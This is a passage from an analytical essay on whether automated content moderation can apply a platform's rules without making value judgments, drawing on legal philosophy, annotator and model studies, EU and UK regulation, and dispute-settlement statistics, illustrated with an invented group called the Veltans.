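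In experiments by Flanagan and colleagues, people were more likely to find a rule violation when the dog's owner was cruel. A model that ignores sympathy might avoid this, which would help anyone who wants to restrain reviewers. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* offers two interpretations of the judges' behaviour, that they are fallible or that they are wise. The model's consistency is a defect if a sympathetic defendant deserves a different result.

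The experiment tested one old model on one case, and following precedent differs from following the words of a rule. Other research casts doubt on whether models read legal texts consistently. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to "wildly different conclusions", and that models' readings correlated only weakly or moderately with people's. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, also conclude that language models are not yet ready for judges to use.

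*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that people don't match each other closely either. On one set of legal questions, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average answer. GPT-4.1's was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1's was 22.9. By this measure, each model is about as good as one randomly chosen person. But reviewers' errors vary, so a user who loses one decision may win the next, whereas a single model repeats its error on every similar post.

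Some judges and scholars hope that language models can reduce the role of judges' subjective choices. Pruss and Allen reject this hope as a false promise in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Coan and Surden (2025) compare the seeming neutrality of a model's legal analysis to legal formalists' old ambition to limit or eliminate human subjectivity in judging.

The invented platform's guidance requires the removal of posts that present a group as fit only for menial work. A historian posts a 1950s advertisement that presents Veltans this way, captioned only with its date. Someone who reads the guidance literally removes the post. Someone who considers the guidance's purpose may keep it, since the historian is documenting contempt rather than spreading it. A model that always reads the guidance literally needs no opinion about Veltans. But adopting that approach is itself a value judgment, as it is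 for Hart's judge who always chooses the most obvious meaning. Here, it makes enforcement more predictable but removes the historian's post.

The policy team could make this choice itself by adding "apply the wording even when the result seems to defeat its purpose". If the policy doesn't address the choice, the model's training decides it. Chakrabarti and colleagues made it openly by aiming for faithful interpretation of a policy's "plain meaning". OpenAI rewarded Safety Reasoner for matching human experts. If those experts usually favoured purpose over wording when the two conflicted, the tool will have learned to do the same, whether or not anybody intended it.

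Contradictory policies do not remove this influence. They prevent a model from learning that mockery of Veltans is always a violation, because the labels on such posts vary from one policy to the next. But the model could still learn a habit of interpretation that is the same under every policy. If the people who settled the edge cases always read exceptions narrowly, the model could learn to do the same, and a platform would get a narrow reading of its exceptions without having asked for one.

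Reading a policy literally also doesn't help when the text contains an evaluative word. Even the most literal reader of "posts that degrade people" has to decide whether the Veltan cleaner's caption degrades anyone.

### Whether the model has values

Version (a) of the separation claim is that the system has no standing tendency to favour some outcomes over others, apart from the rule in force. Researchers disagree about whether language models have values in any stronger sense than having such a tendency.

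*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The choices were consistent enough to describe with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Larger models chose more consistently, and the paper concluded that value systems emerge in a meaningful sense. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion. It tested the cultural values that models appear to express and found that these changed with how the questions were presented.

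The two findings can both be true. A model's choices may be consistent when the questions have the same form but shift when the form changes. The studies also measured different things, preferences between two outcomes in one and opinions on a survey in the other. Neither tested whether models can apply a policy, so a model with strong preferences in these tests might still set them aside when it has a clear rule to follow.

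Sterkenburg avoids the question by looking for values only in the choices of the people who design an algorithm. On this view, a model that flags too many mild insults has no attitude to insults, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high has no preference for warm weather. Any values belong to the designers, who selected the training data and decided which errors to penalise. People may also be responsible for releasing a faulty model.

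These differences may not matter to a user. Suppose a model removes jokes about Veltans more often than identical jokes about another nationality, under a policy that treats the two groups alike. The policy doesn't justify this disparity, whether the cause is a stable preference, an accident of phrasing or a careless choice of training data. gemma4 and qwen3.5 reached different verdicts from the same text, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested often gave the same verdict when the criteria called for different ones. These results hold on all three views, and they show that the written policy did not fully determine the models' verdicts, whether or not a model has values.

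The remedy depends on whether the tendency is stable and where it comes from. A platform can measure a stable tendency and compensate for it, such as by requiring a higher score before it removes jokes about Veltans. An unstable tendency is harder to correct because test results for one wording of the policy are a poor guide to results for another, so the platform would have to repeat its tests every time someone edited the policy. If the tendency comes from the training data, only the developer can remove it, and the platform's main option is to switch models.

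Platforms can look for such tendencies by running several models on the same posts. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) announced an October 2026 workshop where moderation staff would do this with a section of their own rules and a few examples on which they already had a view. The examples matter because models may give the same answer for the wrong reasons. All the systems that Chance and Chang tested did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities, so a platform that looked only for disagreement between models could miss that failure. To catch it, the platform needs cases that people have already decided, which means someone there must first decide how to treat, for example, a joke by a Veltan about Veltans.

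## Discretion and who answers for it

The policy does not specify whether Veltans may joke about themselves, so applying the rule to the Veltan cleaner's caption requires a value judgment, and version (b) of the separation claim is false for that caption. Version (c) may still be true, because it requires only that an observer can trace each value judgment to a human authorised to make it. A company can authorise its reviewers to make such judgments, much as a hospital lets nurses decide which patient a doctor should see first.

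The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished several senses in which an official has discretion. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, since he must use judgment to work out who they are. An umpire has discretion in another weak sense if no other official can reverse his decision. But if the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men, the sergeant has discretion in a strong sense, because the lieutenant has set no standard for the choice. People can still criticise the sergeant for choosing stupidly.

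A reviewer who works out what the policy team would think of a condescending compliment has only weak discretion, and he applies the team's values. The reviewer who received the Veltan cleaner's caption seems to have had strong discretion. Dworkin would have disagreed, because he thought that when a judge runs out of rules, the principles that best justify the existing law still bind him. Hart thought the judge sometimes has to choose. Dworkin's view is more plausible for courts than for platforms, because a judge can search centuries of reasoned decisions for principles, while a content policy may be a few years old and a compromise between managers who disagreed.

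Officials also use discretion that nobody meant to give them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have too many cases for the time available. They cope by adopting routines, and these routines become the policy that the public experiences. A content reviewer with half a minute for each post might start removing anything that mentions both Veltans and cleaning. Unlike Simon's ideal subordinate, who takes his values from his superiors, this reviewer has made a policy that his superiors may never hear about. Ong, drawing on the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, similarly concludes that institutions nearly always use more discretion than appears in their formal rules.

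### How annotators rank principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, found a way to measure some of this hidden policy. They studied annotators who compare two answers from an AI system and choose the better or safer one. Developers use such choices to train models. The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured, if either. Every pair of answers then belonged to one of three categories:

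- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" fits a principle of referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Annotators need discretion in the second and third categories. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs in two widely used datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and one from Anthropic.

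Annotators' choices in these conflicts show how they rank the principles. For example, if avoiding racism conflicts with protecting free speech in 50 pairs, and annotators choose the less racist answer in 40, avoiding racism wins 80% of the time. Buyl and colleagues combined such results into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. In Anthropic's data, annotators gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle won every time.

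The researchers then compared the annotators' ranking with those of several models. The discrepancy between two rankings is the share of pairs of principles they put in opposite orders, so it would average 50% for random rankings. The table also shows how often each annotator or model chose the answer that a consensus of principles opposed. In each cell, the first figure is for Anthropic's data and the second for PKU-SafeRLHF.

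| Who or what chose | Choices against a consensus | Discrepancy with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 29%, 14% | – |
| Two reward models trained on the human choices | 22–23%, 13–14% | 14–21%, 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9%, 7% | 37%, 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16%, 8% | 53%, 16% |
| Llama-3 8B, trained with a reward model | 67%, 50% | 71%, 52% |

A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. The two reward models in the table reproduced the human ranking fairly well, but training Llama with one of them did not bring Llama closer to that ranking. Llama's discrepancy on Anthropic's data was 69% before this training and 71% after.

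Buyl and colleagues call a choice against a consensus "arbitrary" and compare current practice to a kangaroo court. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the text. Both descriptions are too harsh on the annotators, who had never received these 21 principles. The researchers chose the principles afterwards and counted even a single relevant one as a consensus. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle favoured. The 29% therefore measures how often people departed from a policy that nobody had asked them to apply.

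The annotators' instructions matter more for version (c). Anthropic wrote that it had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions to define "helpfulness" and "harmfulness". It knowingly gave them something close to strong discretion. An observer can trace the low priority of free speech to people the company had allowed to make such judgments, though none of them decided on that ranking, which emerged from thousands of separate choices. A platform could calculate the same kind of ranking from its reviewers' decisions and show it to a policy director, who could approve or change it.

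### Sending hard cases to people

Schneier proposes sending hard cases to humans, which could limit discretion without giving up automation. The machine would decide only the cases that need no value judgment, and an authorised person would decide the rest.

One objection is that picking out the hard cases already takes judgment. A post is hard if it raises a question of value that the rule leaves open, and a program may have to understand the rule's purpose to notice the question. A program that reads the compliment about humble Veltans as praise will treat it as an easy case. A second program could check the first, but the same doubt applies to it. If a person does the checking, they have to read every post, and the program saves no work.

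This regress stops if the criterion for referral doesn't mention hardness. A policy director can order the system to refer every user-reported post that names a nationality, every post with a score between 0.6 and 0.9, or every post on which two models disagree. A program can apply these criteria without judging what is degrading. They are descriptive proxies, so they will miss some hard cases, but the director can have staff check a sample of unreferred posts and can decide how many misses to tolerate. This reply is convincing about authority, but it doesn't ensure that an authorised person sees each hard case.

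Errors a system makes with high confidence, such as giving the compliment about humble Veltans a very low score, are the most likely to go unnoticed. Suppose a platform decides a million posts without referring them to staff, and 40 are condescending compliments about Veltans that it should have removed. If staff check 5,000 of the million at random, there is about an 82% chance that they will see none of the 40. But if someone thinks to look at the posts that name Veltans, and there are 2,000 of them, staff who check 500 at random can expect to find ten.

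Languages with fewer speakers may be a blind spot of this kind. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes posts that digiQ, a Slovak association, challenged after platforms left them up. Most contained hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that had never been assessed. The Appeals Centre, an independent body in Dublin that reviews platforms' decisions, found that 84% of the posts it could examine broke the platforms' rules. Because digiQ chose which posts to challenge, this figure is not an error rate for Slovak posts in general. Still, no referral system had brought these posts to a person who would remove them.

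Referral also fails if the person who receives a case accepts the machine's judgment without checking it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than those without it. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it. Content review is a different task, but a reviewer who sees "0.88, likely violation" beside a caption has a similar reason to stop looking. A platform can test for this by occasionally showing reviewers a wrong score, or reduce the risk by hiding the score until they have decided.

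It also matters who reviews the case. If the Veltan caption goes to a contractor who has no more guidance than the machine, a human reviews it but has no authority to settle the question. Version (c) requires the case to reach someone the company has appointed to decide what its rule means.

### Borrowing the standard from law or human rights

A platform could avoid choosing its own values by removing only what the law forbids. The rules would then have more authority behind them, because a legislature has a better mandate than a company's policy team to decide what people may say. But whoever applies the rules would still have to use a good deal of judgment.

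The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves it to existing national and EU law to specify which kinds of speech are illegal, as AlgorithmWatch's *DSA explained* points out. Users can report content as illegal, and the platform must decide and tell them the result. A company that receives a report about the Veltan caption therefore has to apply a country's hate speech law before any court has considered the post.

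The United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* describes how a platform should make such decisions. The platform must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, using all the relevant information reasonably available. What counts as reasonably available depends partly on the company's size and on whether people or automated systems make the judgment. HSF Kramer's *What is illegal content and what are the key duties under the OSA* (2024) explains that reasonable grounds exist when two conditions hold:

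1. The platform can reasonably infer every element of the offence, including the mental ones, such as intent.
2. It has no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed.

Suppose someone reports the caption under section 4A of Britain's Public Order Act 1986, which prohibits intentionally causing a person harassment, alarm or distress with threatening, abusive or insulting words. The platform has to infer from a photograph and a line of text whether the author meant to distress anyone, which is a difficult question of fact. It also has to decide whether the words are insulting, and whether the author might succeed with the defence that his conduct was reasonable. If nothing in the post suggests a defence, that counts against the author, who may be the only person with evidence for one.

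Ofcom, the British communications regulator, must publish guidance on these judgments. The current version, *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), has separate chapters on terrorism, on threats, abuse and hate, and on other groups of offences. Guidance can list signs of intent and explain each defence, but the platform still has to decide whether the signs in a particular post are strong enough. "Reasonable grounds" also doesn't translate into a probability, so companies that rely on classifiers have to choose their own thresholds.

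A defender of separation can answer that the platform is only predicting what a court would decide, which is a question of fact. This answer works where courts have decided many similar cases. Otherwise, the platform has to judge for itself what is reasonable, and a court may never review its decision.

The law also governs only a small part of moderation. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions and did not concern content reported as illegal. In Britain, Ofcom noted in its consultation on illegal harms that services may also remove more than the law requires if their terms make this clear.

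International human rights law might cover the rest. In 2018 David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on freedom of expression, recommended that large platforms adopt it as their standard. Under the main treaty, a restriction on speech must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary for that aim. Dvoskin Dannecker, in *Neutral Governance*, argues that supporters of the proposal imagine a neutral system in which nobody loses, and that the standard changes when they apply it to companies. For a state, a basis in law means that a body with the authority to make law has imposed the restriction. Platforms have no such body, so supporters require only that rules be clear and precise, which omits the lawmaking authority that version (c) needs.

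The other requirements also leave room for choice. When Dvoskin Dannecker wrote, the Oversight Board had found a legitimate aim behind every Facebook rule it had considered, including the broad ban on nudity. Kaye advises against banning denial of historical atrocities, but then refers readers to a six-factor test. Deciding what is "necessary" means weighing speech against harm, and Dvoskin Dannecker worries that the framework gives this task to experts at the expense of ordinary politics. The framework is still useful because it obliges a company to give reasons in terms that outsiders can challenge, but it doesn't settle whether the Veltan cleaner's joke may stay up.

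### What appeals and reversals show

An appeal lets someone else make the judgment again. Under the DSA, platforms have to let users appeal internally, and the Commission reports that they reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in about two years. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 from the largest platforms' own reports. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%, but we can't tell from these percentages whether YouTube makes fewer mistakes, attracts weaker appeals or is slower to admit that it was wrong.

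Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the half-year that Maynard examined, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform. That figure is misleading, because a body often decides for the user when the platform doesn't provide the content. Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

| Decision | Number |
|---|---|
| For the user, because the platform did not provide the content | 7,378 |
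| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 |

The Centre decided for the user in 88% of all these cases, but in only 59% of those where it reviewed the content. User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found against the platform in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1% of those involving substantive legal review, as Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights.)

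The latest figure is higher. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) puts its rate of reversal after review at 74% for the year to September 2026, when it received 43,000 disputes. The Centre began accepting disputes about fraud and scams in December 2025, and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that it found against platforms in 86% of cases where they had left such content up. A growing share of scam cases would raise the overall rate even if platforms' decisions had not become worse.

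None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole. People mostly appeal when they think they can win, and only about one dispute reaches an outside body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decide internally. The arrangement may also favour users. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that users choose which body hears their case and pay nothing, while the platform pays regardless of who wins. A laboratory experiment that influenced the law had found that outside review made moderation more accurate, but its complainants paid a fee that they recovered only if they won, and the decisions were binding. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with platforms on this issue, argue that the present arrangement rewards quantity over quality. A body that depends on attracting users might also favour them,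 though the published rates cannot show whether any does.

A single reversal shows that two decision-makers reached different results, but not why. In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude picture even though both nipples were blurred to comply with Meta's rules. The Appeals Centre could correct this by looking at the picture. In another, TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, but the Centre found that the post did not "degrade" anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the decision. Its first reviewer may have misread the post or had a different idea of what degrades people, and the Centre's short account is consistent with either explanation.

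The bodies' decisions are not binding, so even after a reversal the platform has the final say, which is the kind of discretion that Dworkin's umpire has. By User Rights' measure, the final outcome matched its recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Outside review also depends on platforms handing over the evidence. The Appeals Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in the year to September 2026 and received two. Without the post, outsiders can't find out what judgment the company made or who made it.

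### Which choices can have a name attached

A company makes many of the value judgments in enforcement before it reviews any particular post. It can record each of the following choices, with the reasons for it and the name of the person who approved it.

| Choice | What it partly decides | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Which harms count | The text, the worked examples and known errors |
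| Annotator pool | Whose reactions count | Who the annotators are, and in what proportions |
| Label question | How strict the rule is in practice | Whether annotators report features or violations, and how they treat doubt |
| Method of combining labels | Who prevails when annotators disagree | The voting rule, or the seats on a jury like Gordon and colleagues' |
| Threshold | Which mistakes to risk | The score, and the ratio of costs it implies |
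| Referral criterion | Which posts a person sees | The criterion, who receives the posts, and what audits of the rest have found |

Other choices arise only when a particular case comes up. Before the cleaners adopted the strike slogan "We pick up after you", nobody could have decided whether it degrades Veltans. The same is true when two aims of a policy conflict over a post in a way the drafters hadn't imagined, or when reading the policy literally gives a result nobody expected. A company can decide in advance who will settle such questions, but not what the answers will be. If a reviewer settles one, the company can record the reviewer's name and reason, and the policy team can turn the answer into guidance for the next case.

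If a language model settles the question, no human has made that judgment. The director who chose the model can still answer for the result, as a dog's owner answers for a bite. Whether version (c) is true then depends on what tracing a judgment to a human means. If it means finding someone who must explain the removal and put it right, a company can always meet that requirement by appointing someone. If it means finding someone who considered the question and had the authority to decide it, (c) is false for this post.

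Accountability may require only that someone answer for a verdict, but people who want to stop reviewers from imposing their own morals need someone with authority to have made the decision, and appointing a person to take the blame doesn't achieve that. The director could review a sample of the model's verdicts each week and adopt or reverse them. An adopted verdict would become the director's own judgment for later posts. But the model removed the cleaners' slogan on the morning of their strike, so they would have lost their audience before anyone with authority had considered it.
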